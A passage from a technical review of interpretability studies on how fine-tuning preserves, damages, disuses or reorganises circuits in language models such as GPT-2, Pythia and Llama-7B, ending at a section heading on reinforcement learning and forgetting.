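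They next trained linear probes to read the number of a's from each layer's output. In most settings, the probes did about as well on the fine-tuned model as on the pretrained one. Where the new data followed the pattern, this is weak evidence that the model retained more than the shortcut requires, because a model that adds one to the number of a's has to represent that number. The probes were more accurate when more of the fine-tuning strings followed the pattern. The new task rewarded keeping the old circuit, which most fine-tuning data would not do.

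The third test, reverse fine-tuning, trained the model on the old task again. A model that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered its ability to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. A model that had rarely counted b's needed about 3,000. A comparison model pretrained to count b's took 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and learned only at the higher of two learning rates. The first model needed far fewer steps than the comparison model, but the second, which had lost the most ability, needed only about a third fewer.

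Some of the strongest evidence for disuse comes from a variation with three markers that all meant "count". In pretraining, the first marker appeared with every letter, and the other two only with a's. After fine-tuning the model to count b's with the first marker, that marker no longer made it count a's, but the other two still did, with perfect accuracy, as long as b's had been common enough in pretraining. The circuit still worked without retraining or surgery, and only its usual trigger no longer activated it.

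### A check on children's stories

Jain and colleagues repeated the probing and reverse fine-tuning on language models with 91 million parameters, which they had trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their version, each story came with instructions that could list features such as dialogue or a twist. They then tried three ways of removing the model's ability to write twists. The simplest was to fine-tune it on stories without twists. A harsher method also paired stories that had no twist with the instruction to include one, which taught the model to ignore that instruction.

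The simplest method left twists in 44% or 69% of the stories the model wrote, depending on the learning rate. The harsher one reduced them to 12%, the same share as in a control model that had never seen a story with a twist. The researchers then trained the models on stories with twists:

| Steps of retraining | Fine-tuned to ignore the instruction | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
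| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The fine-tuned model had a head start, but the control eventually caught up. The figures are for the higher learning rate. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 identified the twists and was right 92% of the time in a separate test, so some of the 12% could be mistakes. Nearly all the percentages in the experiment are also close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on only about 16 stories. The loss is clearer evidence, because on stories with twists the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30–300 steps to a level the control never reached.

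After fine-tuning, probes could still detect whether a story contained a twist almost as accurately as before. Writing a twist takes more than recognising one, so this result shows only that part of the ability survived.

### When the old ability was really lost

In the compiled model, whether the old circuit survived depended on the learning rate and on whether the new data allowed the shortcut. With a rate of 0.01 and no shortcut, the attention head began to attend to b's but still attended to a's. With a rate of 0.1 and no shortcut, training distorted the old attention pattern, and the model learned to count b's in a different way. With the shortcut available, the head still attended to a's at the highest rate.

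Retraining confirmed the difference. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, retraining at only 0.0001 restored the old pattern, but after fine-tuning at 0.1, even retraining at 0.001 did not. A higher rate might have worked, but it would then have been hard to tell recovery from learning the task again.

A learning rate that is safe for one circuit can damage another. Jain and colleagues also compiled a program that sorted the letters of a string in its first layer and read off the fifth-largest in its last. They then fine-tuned the model to report a letter of a different rank. At a learning rate of 0.0001, fine-tuning changed the last step but left the sorting intact, and the model got 91.1% of the new answers right. A rate of 0.001 had preserved the counting program's attention to a's, but here it distorted the sorting, which the new task also needed, and accuracy on that task fell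 to 28.5%.

In the grammar-trained model, the old ability suffered most when the new one was unfamiliar. The following accuracies at counting a's come from models fine-tuned to count b's for 10,000 steps without the shortcut, and tested on strings without the pattern:

| Share of b's in the pretraining examples | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.2% | 9.5% |
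| 10% | 85.3% | 92.6% |
| 30% | 97.5% | 14.7% |

The bottom row shows how much the learning rate can matter, although the middle row does not follow the same trend. Probes also found less information about a's after training at the higher rate, especially in models that had rarely counted b's. But even after training at the higher rate, reverse fine-tuning at a low rate restored the ability. A compiled model may be easier to break than a model that learned the task, because its weights are very sparse and it contains only the mechanism the researchers wrote into it, while a learned model may have spare components.

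The grammar-trained model also represents ordinary forgetting better, because its inputs include a marker for which letter to count, so the two tasks never assign different answers to the same input. The compiled model has no such marker, so fine-tuning trains it to give a new answer to the same string, which contradicts the old task. In the grammar-trained model, losing the ability to count a's is a side effect of fine-tuning, and the loss was still severe when the model had to learn to count b's almost from scratch.

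### Strengthening a known circuit

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, started with the two-names circuit in GPT-2 small, in which S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They first fine-tuned the model on 6,360 correct two-name sentences to see how training that supports the circuit affects it.

The average logit difference rose from 3.55 to 6.32 after one epoch (one pass through the data), 11.56 after three and 26.83 after 100. The researchers found no new mechanism and call the effect circuit amplification. After three epochs, the circuit alone had a logit difference of 11.50. The heads of the original circuit accounted for all but 2.2 of this, so most of the gain came from existing heads performing the same functions more strongly. For example, one name mover attended less to the repeated name. The rest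 came from heads that took on existing roles. One backup head became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

The negative name movers also grew stronger, even though they make the right answer less likely. Self-repair increased as well, so ablating a head could understate its contribution even more in the fine-tuned model than in the original.

A change in a circuit during fine-tuning is therefore not in itself evidence of harm. In this experiment, the circuit's share of the model grew from 1.92% after one epoch to 2.68% after 100, and the model was much better at the task.

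### Training against the circuit

The researchers then made three altered versions of the data, each meant to disrupt a particular part of the circuit. The example sentence in the table is "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Rebecca".

| Altered ending | Name movers | S-inhibition heads | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie" (a random name) | Stop copying "Rebecca" | Reduce attention to both names | Lose much of their function |
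| "Mark gave flowers to Mark" (the subject) | Copy "Mark" | Have almost no effect | Suppress "Mark" |
| "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca" (a different giver) | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

With random names, the model still slightly preferred the right answer after three epochs, but it lost this preference with further training. For a sentence in which John gives milk to someone, "Mary" had a logit of 21.70 after three epochs and "Elizabeth", a name not in the sentence, had 21.40, making "Mary" only about 1.35 times as likely. A test that only checked whether the model ranked "Mary" above "John" could have missed most of the damage.

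After five epochs of fine-tuning on examples with the subject as the answer, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, or odds of over 60,000 to 1 against the right name. This change did not require a new circuit. The name movers still copied a name, but they now copied the subject's. Chhabra and colleagues found that removing the S-inhibition heads from the fine-tuned model by mean ablation had almost no effect, so the signal about which name to avoid had largely gone.

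The third dataset still had "Rebecca" as its answer, so copying the indirect object remained correct. This may be why the dataset left the circuit unchanged.

### What cross-model patching adds

To locate the changes, Chhabra and colleagues used cross-model patching, inserting the attention pattern of one head at a time from the model trained to give the subject as the answer into the original model. The patches that lowered the logit difference most were largely in heads of the original circuit. Patching a few other heads also had an effect, including one in the ninth layer that had become a new name mover and copied the subject. The results were similar when they patched whole head outputs and when they repeated the tests with random names.

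The researchers conclude that the corruption is localised to the circuit, but their test supports a narrower claim because it measures only how each patch affects the two-names task. Heads outside the circuit have little influence on that task, so they could have changed just as much without affecting the score. To show that training had mainly changed the circuit, the researchers would also have to compare the weights or test unrelated abilities.

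Patching a changed head into the original model shows that the change can do harm, but not that patching the original head back into the fine-tuned model would restore the ability. The second test is needed to connect the change to the loss. The name movers could also have changed their behaviour only because the signal from the S-inhibition heads changed. Giving the fine-tuned name movers their original inputs would show whether that is the reason.

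The paper found that feedforward layers after the first contributed little, both before and after the corruption. But it tested the layers one at a time, so it could have missed a joint change in several of them.

### Retraining on clean data

When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, both the ability and its circuit returned, a recovery they call neuroplasticity. The circuit had many of the same heads in their old roles, plus a few new ones. It was also stronger than the original, as it was after ordinary training on the task. Its faithfulness was 95% in the model corrupted with random names and 96% in the one corrupted with the subject dataset.

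The same heads returned to the same roles, which suggests that the corrupted model kept some trace of the circuit, because a model starting from nothing would be no more likely to use those heads than others. But the speed of the recovery is hard to interpret. The retraining lasted as long as the corruption, three epochs for one dataset and five for the other. The clean sentences also teach the task directly, and three epochs of training on them had more than tripled the logit difference of an undamaged model. Without a comparison model that never had the circuit, like the one Jain and colleagues used, the experiment can't show whether the circuit was dormant or quickly rebuilt.

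### The same test on the greater-than circuit

Chhabra and colleagues repeated the experiment on the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a span of years with a later year. They trained the model on sentences in which the second year came before the first, such as a war that lasted from 1713 to 1712. After three epochs, the total probability it gave to earlier years was 97 percentage points higher than the total for later years. When trained on correct sentences instead, the model favoured later years by 95 points.

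Most of the attention heads dropped out of the circuit. The one remaining head that the researchers examined closely still attended to the first year and passed it on. The response of the feedforward layers changed most. Layer 9 now raised the logits of earlier years instead of later ones, and other feedforward layers behaved similarly. After three epochs of retraining on correct sentences, the difference was back at 94 points, layer 9 favoured later years again, and heads that had dropped out had returned.

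The greater-than task is a useful second case because it relies on different components from the two-names task. In the two-names task, the signal from the S-inhibition heads failed. In the greater-than task, some of the signal still reached the feedforward layers, which turned it into the opposite answer.

### Is this what happens in ordinary forgetting?

The altered datasets present the same kind of sentence as the old task but reward a different answer, so every training step that reduces the new error works against the old circuit. Ordinary forgetting, by contrast, is a side effect of learning something else. A model fine-tuned to answer questions about industrial equipment gets no training signal that the two-names circuit is wrong, and may hardly activate it.

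The paper's own data bear this out. Chhabra and colleagues also examined versions of GPT-2 that other people had fine-tuned for ordinary purposes:

| Fine-tuning data | Logit difference of the model | Logit difference of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.55 | About 3.1 |
| Instructions and responses (Dolly) | 5.39 | 5.28 |
| Mathematics | 4.50 | 4.36 |
| Wikipedia text | 3.46 | 3.46 |

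None of the three lost the ability, and two got better at it, so there was no forgetting for circuit damage to explain. Ordinary data may well exercise this circuit, because many English texts mention two people and then one of them again. Fine-tuning could do more harm to an ability that the new data don't exercise.

The corruption experiments show that fine-tuning can disable a known circuit within a few epochs by changing the role of a few kinds of component. They don't measure how often this happens when the fine-tuning isn't designed to cause it.

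### In-context learning that fades

A model can also lose a mechanism when its training data stay the same. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), using a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no feedforward layers. As in their earlier work on induction heads, the model had to label a handwritten character after seeing two labelled examples. This time each character always had the same label, so the model could either find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or remember the label from training.

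To tell the strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in test sequences. Suppose a character had label 24 throughout training but appears next to label 25 in the test. A model that learns from the context answers 25, while one that relies on memory answers 24. Early in training, the model used the context. After about 3 million sequences, the memory strategy began to develop alongside the context strategy, and by about 20 million it had taken over.

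In its final strategy, the model remembered which label belonged to a character but still produced its answer by copying that label from the sequence, so it did little better than chance when the right label was absent.

### The part of the circuit that changed

During in-context learning, the model used an ordinary induction circuit, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. In the final model, the first-layer heads attended mostly to the current position instead of the previous one. The second-layer heads selected and copied a label much as before.

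Singh and colleagues tested this by swapping weights between points in a single training run. They first put the second layer and unembedding matrix from the end of training into earlier versions of the model. This made almost no difference to behaviour at any point after the circuit had formed, so the final induction heads could still do in-context learning with input from the earlier first layer. They then fixed the first layer and the starting vectors at an earlier state while the rest of the model continued to change, and the behaviour stopped changing.

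This is stronger evidence than a comparison of attention patterns because it shows that the old first layer is enough to bring back the lost strategy. But it only narrows the change down to half the network, and the exchanged half included the starting vectors as well as the eight heads.

The two layers also remained connected. The final model was right 98.7% of the time when the sequence contained the correct label but not the matching character. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys reduced this to 57.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. Testing only whether the induction heads still depended on the first layer could therefore have missed that they were now receiving different information.

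### Cooperation and competition between strategies

The shared second layer explains why the temporary strategy, in-context learning, appears at all. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels from one sequence to the next, so that only in-context learning could work, a new model had difficulty learning the task. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a model that had ended up with the other, slower strategy. Learning the slower strategy had therefore helped to build parts that in-context learning could use.

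They describe this with a simplified loss:

$$L = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The vector $a$ stands for the first layer's role in in-context learning, $d$ for its role in the later strategy, and $b$ and $c$ for the shared second layer. Stars mark the target values, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all its parts are in place. The last term penalizes keeping both $a$ and $d$.

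In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ only 20, so the model learns $a$ first. Because of the constant $\mu$, even perfect in-context learning leaves some error until $d$ is fully learned, so training continues to improve $d$. Once $d$ is strong, the last term pushes $a$ back to zero, while the shared parts stay unchanged.

The equation also predicts that in-context learning will persist if it is just as accurate in the long run, which corresponds to $\mu = 0$. In the real model, it was probably less accurate because it had to match two different drawings of a character, while the label in memory never varied. When the researchers made the drawing in the context identical to the one in the question, in-context learning persisted. In a 12-layer transformer with feedforward layers, the same change kept it from declining during the experiment.

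The surviving half of the circuit could still become unusable under some conditions. In a separate run, the researchers used data that only the later strategy could solve. Second layers taken from that run after about 10 to 32 million sequences could still support in-context learning in a new model, but those taken later could not. Once the later strategy had fully formed, switching to data that allowed both strategies did not bring in-context learning back. A part that two abilities share can thus remain usable for a long time but eventually become too specialised if training never requires one of them.

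The model continued to do well on its training task, so this is not catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense. But it shows that training on data an old mechanism could handle perfectly may not preserve that mechanism. If developers mix old examples into new training data, the model has to keep answering them correctly, but it may start using a different mechanism to do so.

### Comparing the four accounts

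The results fit different accounts, sometimes within a single experiment:

| Experiment | What stopped working | What still worked | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting b's with the shortcut | Reporting the number of a's | Counting the a's | Circuit disuse |
| Counting b's without the shortcut at a high learning rate (compiled model) | Attention to the a's | No intact part identified | Circuit damage |
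| Two names, with the subject as the answer | The signal from the S-inhibition heads | Copying by the name movers | Circuit damage at one step |
| Years in reverse order | The feedforward layers' preference for later years | Some heads that supply the first year | Circuit damage, with the input partly preserved |
| Fading in-context learning | The previous-token heads | The induction heads | Circuit damage in the first layer |

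Whether a change counts as damage or disuse depends on how large a unit is examined. The induction heads in the last row are intact and have a new use, but the whole induction circuit no longer exists because one of its links is gone. A study of only the second layer would report disuse, while a study of only the first would report damage.

Readout misalignment is harder to find in these experiments. The experiment with reversed years comes closest, because the feedforward layers received information about the first year and responded to it wrongly. But training had rewarded that wrong response, whereas true misalignment would be a by-product of learning something else. None of the three papers tested for misalignment by patching old representations into a fine-tuned model and then separately adjusting the components that read them.

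Whether a circuit survived depended in large part on how the new task related to it. The circuit survived when the new task could use its result, as with the shortcut, but some part of it changed function when the training contradicted it or favoured a competing mechanism. Most fine-tuning data for language models neither need the old circuit nor oppose it. The closest case in these experiments is the grammar-trained model that learned to count b's without the shortcut. It lost up to 90% of its accuracy on a's, and probes recovered less information about them, but it relearned that earlier task faster than the comparison model.

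Drift spread throughout the model could also explain that mixture, and these experiments can hardly rule it out. The researchers looked for changes in mechanisms they already knew, so they could have detected a change elsewhere only if it affected the same few tasks. The distortion at high learning rates could be general drift that reached the circuit. To check, a researcher could make random changes of the same size throughout the model and see whether they did as much harm.

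## Circuits before and after fine-tuning in larger language models

Llama-7B has 1,024 attention heads, about seven times as many as GPT-2 small. No one knows in advance how these heads work together, so researchers have to find a circuit in the original model before they can study how fine-tuning changes it. The studies that have done this did not measure forgetting, and most of them examined abilities that fine-tuning improved.

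### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of things mentioned in a text. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The coin is in Box M, the key is in Box T", and so on) and end with an incomplete sentence such as "Box T contains the", where the right answer is "key". Each object comes before its box in the list but after it in the final sentence, so the model can't find the answer just by continuing a repeated sequence. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects.

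The circuit has 72 heads in four groups:

| Group | Heads | Position in the text | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The queried box's label in the list | Attend to the part of the list about that box |
| Position detectors | 20 | The same label in the question | Detect where in the list the right object is |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token | Pass this position on to the value fetchers |
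| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token | Attend to the object at that position and copy it |

The heads in the middle of this chain mostly carry the object's position rather than its name or the label of its box. To show this, the researchers used two prompts with different objects and labels, one asking about the third box and the other about the first. They copied the outputs of the position heads from the third-box run into the first-box run. The model then tended to answer with the third object listed in the prompt about the first box, which was neither the right answer nor an object from the other prompt.

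In follow-up tests on the position transmitters, the patch produced the expected object only about 35% of the time when one prompt had unrelated text before its list, and 25% of the time when it had an extra box in that position. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model numbers the boxes as it reads. They could not establish what the structure readers contribute, and named those heads after their attention pattern.

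### The same heads in three fine-tuned models

They then tested the 72 heads, without adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations between users and a chatbot. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic problems, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B with full fine-tuning.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
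|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (full fine-tuning) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 0.01 or less, so the old circuit still worked in all three models. The 72 heads were more accurate in the arithmetic models than in Llama-7B, so the drop in faithfulness to 0.89 and 0.88 did not reflect damage to the circuit. The heads' share of the full model's performance fell because the rest of the model had come to contribute more. The researchers ablated only attention heads and left every feedforward layer running, so the test could not detect changes in how those layers contributed to the task.

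A new search in the two arithmetic models found a circuit of 175 heads in each. Prakash and colleagues describe these circuits as approximately supersets of the original. Counting group by group, 54 of the 72 original heads reappear in each new circuit, far more than the about four that two random selections of the same sizes would share. The missing quarter of the original heads are mostly value fetchers.

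The growth from 72 heads to 175 is harder to interpret. Path patching ranks heads by their effect but does not determine how many to include. The researchers started with 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in each arithmetic model before removing the unnecessary ones, so part of the difference in size may come from those starting numbers.

Prakash and colleagues also ran Goat's 175-head circuit in the original Llama-7B, where it scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full model. Many of the additional heads could therefore already help with the task before fine-tuning, and some heads outside the circuit were apparently lowering the full model's score. Prakash and colleagues suspect that these heads work against the right answer, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Fine-tuning may have made use of existing heads more than it created new ones.

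The arithmetic models also performed better after ablation. Llama-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly without its 40 value fetchers. Goat answered 41% correctly without its 68 value fetchers, and FLoat 51%. Fine-tuning probably added backups, much as training on two-name sentences increased self-repair in GPT-2 small.

### Where the improvement arose

Prakash and colleagues used cross-model patching to locate the improvement. They copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B. Copying the value fetchers' outputs made Llama-7B as accurate as the fine-tuned models. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised its accuracy well above its usual level, but by less.

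The value fetchers are the last step in the circuit, so their outputs also reflect any improvement in earlier heads. A separate test suggests that Goat's value fetchers themselves improved. They were up to 20% better than Llama-7B's at supplying the right object, while Goat's position heads carried positions about as well as Llama-7B's. In FLoat, the position heads had improved too.

The patches also worked without any translation between the models. This is evidence against readout misalignment in this circuit, but only for an ability that the model kept.

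### Mathematics that the model could not do before

A model that already performs a task has a circuit that fine-tuning can strengthen. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that most practical fine-tuning instead teaches a model something it does badly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem, such as continuing a number sequence. Before fine-tuning, the model got 16–47% of the answers right in most cases, but less than 10% on the hardest addition and subtraction problems.

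At several points during fine-tuning, they searched for the circuit with a variant of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over five steps between a normal and an altered input. They kept the highest-scoring 5% of edges. Faithfulness was above 70% throughout and usually above 80%, even before fine-tuning, when the model got most answers wrong. A faithful circuit reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

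To measure how much the circuit changed, they counted the edges (or nodes) that entered or left it between one checkpoint and the next, and compared the average count with the size of the initial circuit:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,N}\times 100\%.$$

Here $c_i$ is the count for interval $i$, and $N$ is the number of edges (or nodes) in the initial circuit. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges, and 200 change in the first interval and 100 in the second, the change rate is (20% + 10%) / 2, or 15%.

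Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes on the three tasks in Wang and colleagues' main comparison. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, with two alternatives to LoRA, and in two larger models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Most of the edges that changed were in the middle layers, and the changes became smaller as accuracy improved. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing components, in contrast to earlier reports that it only adds a few components.

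The contrast between nodes and edges is weaker than it appears, partly because nodes almost have to change less. A node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does, so a head with ten edges could lose nine, gain nine others, and still count as unchanged. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks within Gemma-3-12B, without any fine-tuning, and also found much more overlap in nodes than in edges.

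The change rate also measures turnover rather than the final difference, so an edge that leaves the circuit and later returns counts as two changes even though the circuit ends up the same. Some turnover may come from the circuit search itself. Wang and colleagues tested how much their circuits varied when they altered the data, but they used the result to compare trained models with a random one and did not subtract it from the change rate.

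### Using the changes to guide LoRA

If the changed edges matter for learning, giving more trainable parameters to the layers that contain them should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method they call CircuitLoRA. They fine-tuned the model and compared its circuits before and after. They then went back to the original model and fine-tuned it with larger LoRA matrices in the five layers whose edge scores had changed most. As a control, they gave the larger matrices to five random layers.

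| Task | Before fine-tuning | Standard LoRA | Random layers | CircuitLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 92.2% |
| Least common multiples | 18.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Linear functions | 32.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% |

CircuitLoRA trained parameters equal to 0.72% of the model's total, compared with 0.88% for standard LoRA. Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed standard LoRA by 2.46% on average. The comparison with the random-layer control is more important because that control trained exactly as many parameters as CircuitLoRA, and it suggests that the choice of layers matters.

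But the learning rate may explain part of the gain. On number sequences, where CircuitLoRA had its largest advantage, it trained the chosen layers at twice the learning rate of standard LoRA. The paper does not report the control's learning rate. With larger matrices throughout, the advantage over standard LoRA on this task shrank from about nine points to two. The experiment tested only the new task, so it cannot show whether changing these layers harmed the model's earlier abilities.

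More recent work supports the view that the original model's circuit is an incomplete guide to the fine-tuned model's circuit. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tried to predict which components of Mistral-7B would matter after fine-tuning on four tasks. Predictions based on the original model matched the fine-tuned circuit less well than predictions from a method designed to anticipate the changes. The fine-tuned model got every answer right on these tasks, so the comparison again covers only successful learning.

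### Roles that move between heads

The components of a circuit can change even when the method of solving a task does not. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of pretraining in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied four simple tasks, including the two-names task and greater-than.

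In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Near the end of training, the main successor head lost that function just as a head in layer 11 took on more of it. Performance on the tasks did not fall, so other heads must have compensated.

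Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the two-names algorithm had changed. They divided it into three steps, from detecting the repeated name to favouring the right one. They ablated each step's heads and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same point in the computation. These ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed stable after the circuit had formed, even as individual heads gained and lost their roles.

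This test somewhat favours the known algorithm, because the researchers selected heads that already behaved like name movers, S-inhibition heads or other parts of the known circuit. But the percentages would still have fallen if a different mechanism had become responsible for most of the behaviour. The larger concern is that pretraining continued on the same broad mixture of text, which probably kept reinforcing the ability and so favoured replacing any head that dropped out. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset may not reinforce the ability, so roles could disappear without moving to other heads.

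### Why overlap is an imperfect measure

Researchers usually compare two lists of components by their overlap. The most common measure is intersection over union, also called Jaccard similarity. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) also uses intersection over minimum, which divides by the size of the smaller circuit:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}, \qquad \mathrm{IoM} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}.$$

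This choice greatly affects the measured overlap between the entity-tracking circuits. Llama's circuit has 72 heads, Goat's has 175, and they share 54. Fine-tuning seems to have replaced most of the circuit if we use intersection over union (54 / 193, or 28%), but to have preserved most of it if we use intersection over minimum (54 / 72, or 75%).

A circuit can overlap heavily with a working one and still fail. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports an automatically found circuit for the two-names task that included at least 90% of the components in the manually found one but had 0% faithfulness. In a circuit for matching verbs to their subjects, low faithfulness probably came from one missing edge, which connects the input to the first feedforward layer. Fine-tuning could similarly disable a circuit by weakening one crucial connection while leaving the list of components almost unchanged.

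Conversely, two circuits with little in common can perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a part of the network that could perform the two-names task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first result. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the other in every test sentence. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. Random selections of these sizes would share about 46.

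The model needed both the original set of edges and the alternative. When the researchers removed either set and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to guessing between the two names. The other set was still mostly present, but it worked only without interference from the rest of the model. A fine-tuned model could therefore lose an ability while still containing connections that can produce it. The search could choose from about 32,500 edges, so it may also have assembled a combination that the model does not normally use as a unit.

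The way a comparison handles tied scores can also affect the measured overlap between circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The ten highest-scoring heads in each model had an average overlap of 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking the heads that came first in its list, so it often selected the same ones in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

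Neither model was derived from the other, so a low overlap between them is unsurprising. Comparing repeated searches of the same model is more relevant to fine-tuning. For groups of connections, these searches overlapped by 0.78–0.80, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75–0.77 in the model with fewer active weights, so a score near 0.8 can be close to chance. Sheng and Fu recommend that studies report a random baseline, how they handle ties and exactly which kind of circuit they compare.

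The overlap between circuits for different tasks is another baseline for judging how much fine-tuning changes a circuit. In their experiments on mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that the circuits for addition and multiplication shared 51 of their 100 highest-scoring edges. A circuit that kept half of its top edges after fine-tuning might therefore be no more similar to its earlier version than to a circuit for another task. Testing what the components do, as Tigges and colleagues did, is more informative than counting how many remain.

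### A behaviour that declines while its components remain

Behaviour can also change a lot when the components barely change. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a language model less likely to write insults and other toxic text. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other.

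They first looked for the source of toxic text in GPT-2 medium. They trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then searched the feedforward layers for value vectors that pointed in a similar direction to the probe, and many of these vectors favoured swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the residual stream in the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that the direction affects how toxic the output is.

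DPO lowered the score to 0.208 on the same 1,199 prompts, which came from a collection meant to provoke toxic text. The model's ability to predict ordinary text declined only slightly. Every set of weights still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, including the keys and values of the neurons that promote toxic words. But these neurons responded less strongly, because small changes spread over many layers had shifted the residual stream so that it matched their keys less well. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model kept the ability but learned to bypass it.

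This is closest to circuit disuse, because the neurons could still write the same vectors but received less of the input that activates them. It resembles the wrappers in the counting experiments, except that the change was spread through the network. The weight changes look like diffuse drift, but they were evidently coordinated, since random changes of that size would be unlikely to lower toxicity so consistently. The same case can therefore get different labels depending on whether we look at where the weights changed or at what stopped working.

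It is less clear how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from the neurons that Lee and colleagues identified. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined several models, including Mistral-7B, and found that most neurons' activations changed only slightly. The size of the change did not correlate with how closely a neuron's value vector matched the toxic direction, and the paper describes the shifts as largely random. DPO may therefore work through the combined effect of many neurons rather than mainly by lowering the activations of the most toxic ones.

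### From abilities that survive to abilities that are lost

Most of these results fit the hypothesis that circuit damage causes forgetting as well as they fit rival hypotheses. If the hypothesis is true, a model that still performs a task should usually still have a working circuit for it. Prakash and colleagues chose entity tracking because arithmetic training had improved it, and Wang and colleagues trained their models directly on the tasks they tested. Finding working circuits for these tasks reveals little about abilities the same models may have lost.

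The entity-tracking study is evidence against the stronger claim that fine-tuning damages circuits indiscriminately. Fine-tuning on arithmetic problems that contained no boxes updated all of FLoat's weights, yet the old circuit worked better afterward. Arithmetic may, however, have exercised the same mechanism, since solving a problem also requires keeping track of which item is where. Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on conversations, is a more neutral case. Its accuracy on the entity-tracking task barely changed, and the old circuit accounted for 97% of that accuracy. But this is one ability in one model, and conversations also require keeping track of things mentioned earlier.

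The toxicity study is the only one here in which the behaviour declined. It shows that a behaviour can become much rarer while the vectors that produce it stay almost the same, so a decline alone is not evidence of damage. But the training specifically penalised toxic text, whereas ordinary forgetting is a side effect. The training was also mild and changed each weight only slightly. In the compiled counting model, the old mechanism survived mild fine-tuning but broke down at a higher learning rate when the new task did not need it.

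A better test would examine several abilities with known circuits in the same fine-tuned model, including some abilities that got worse. If circuit damage caused the decline, the circuits behind those abilities should have changed function more than the others. If they didn't, something else is probably the cause, even if the circuits differ greatly from those in the original model.

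## Studies that measure circuit change and forgetting together

The studies closest to this test fine-tune the same model in two ways, one of which causes more forgetting. If circuit damage causes the forgetting, that method should also damage the circuits behind the lost abilities more.

### Why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting

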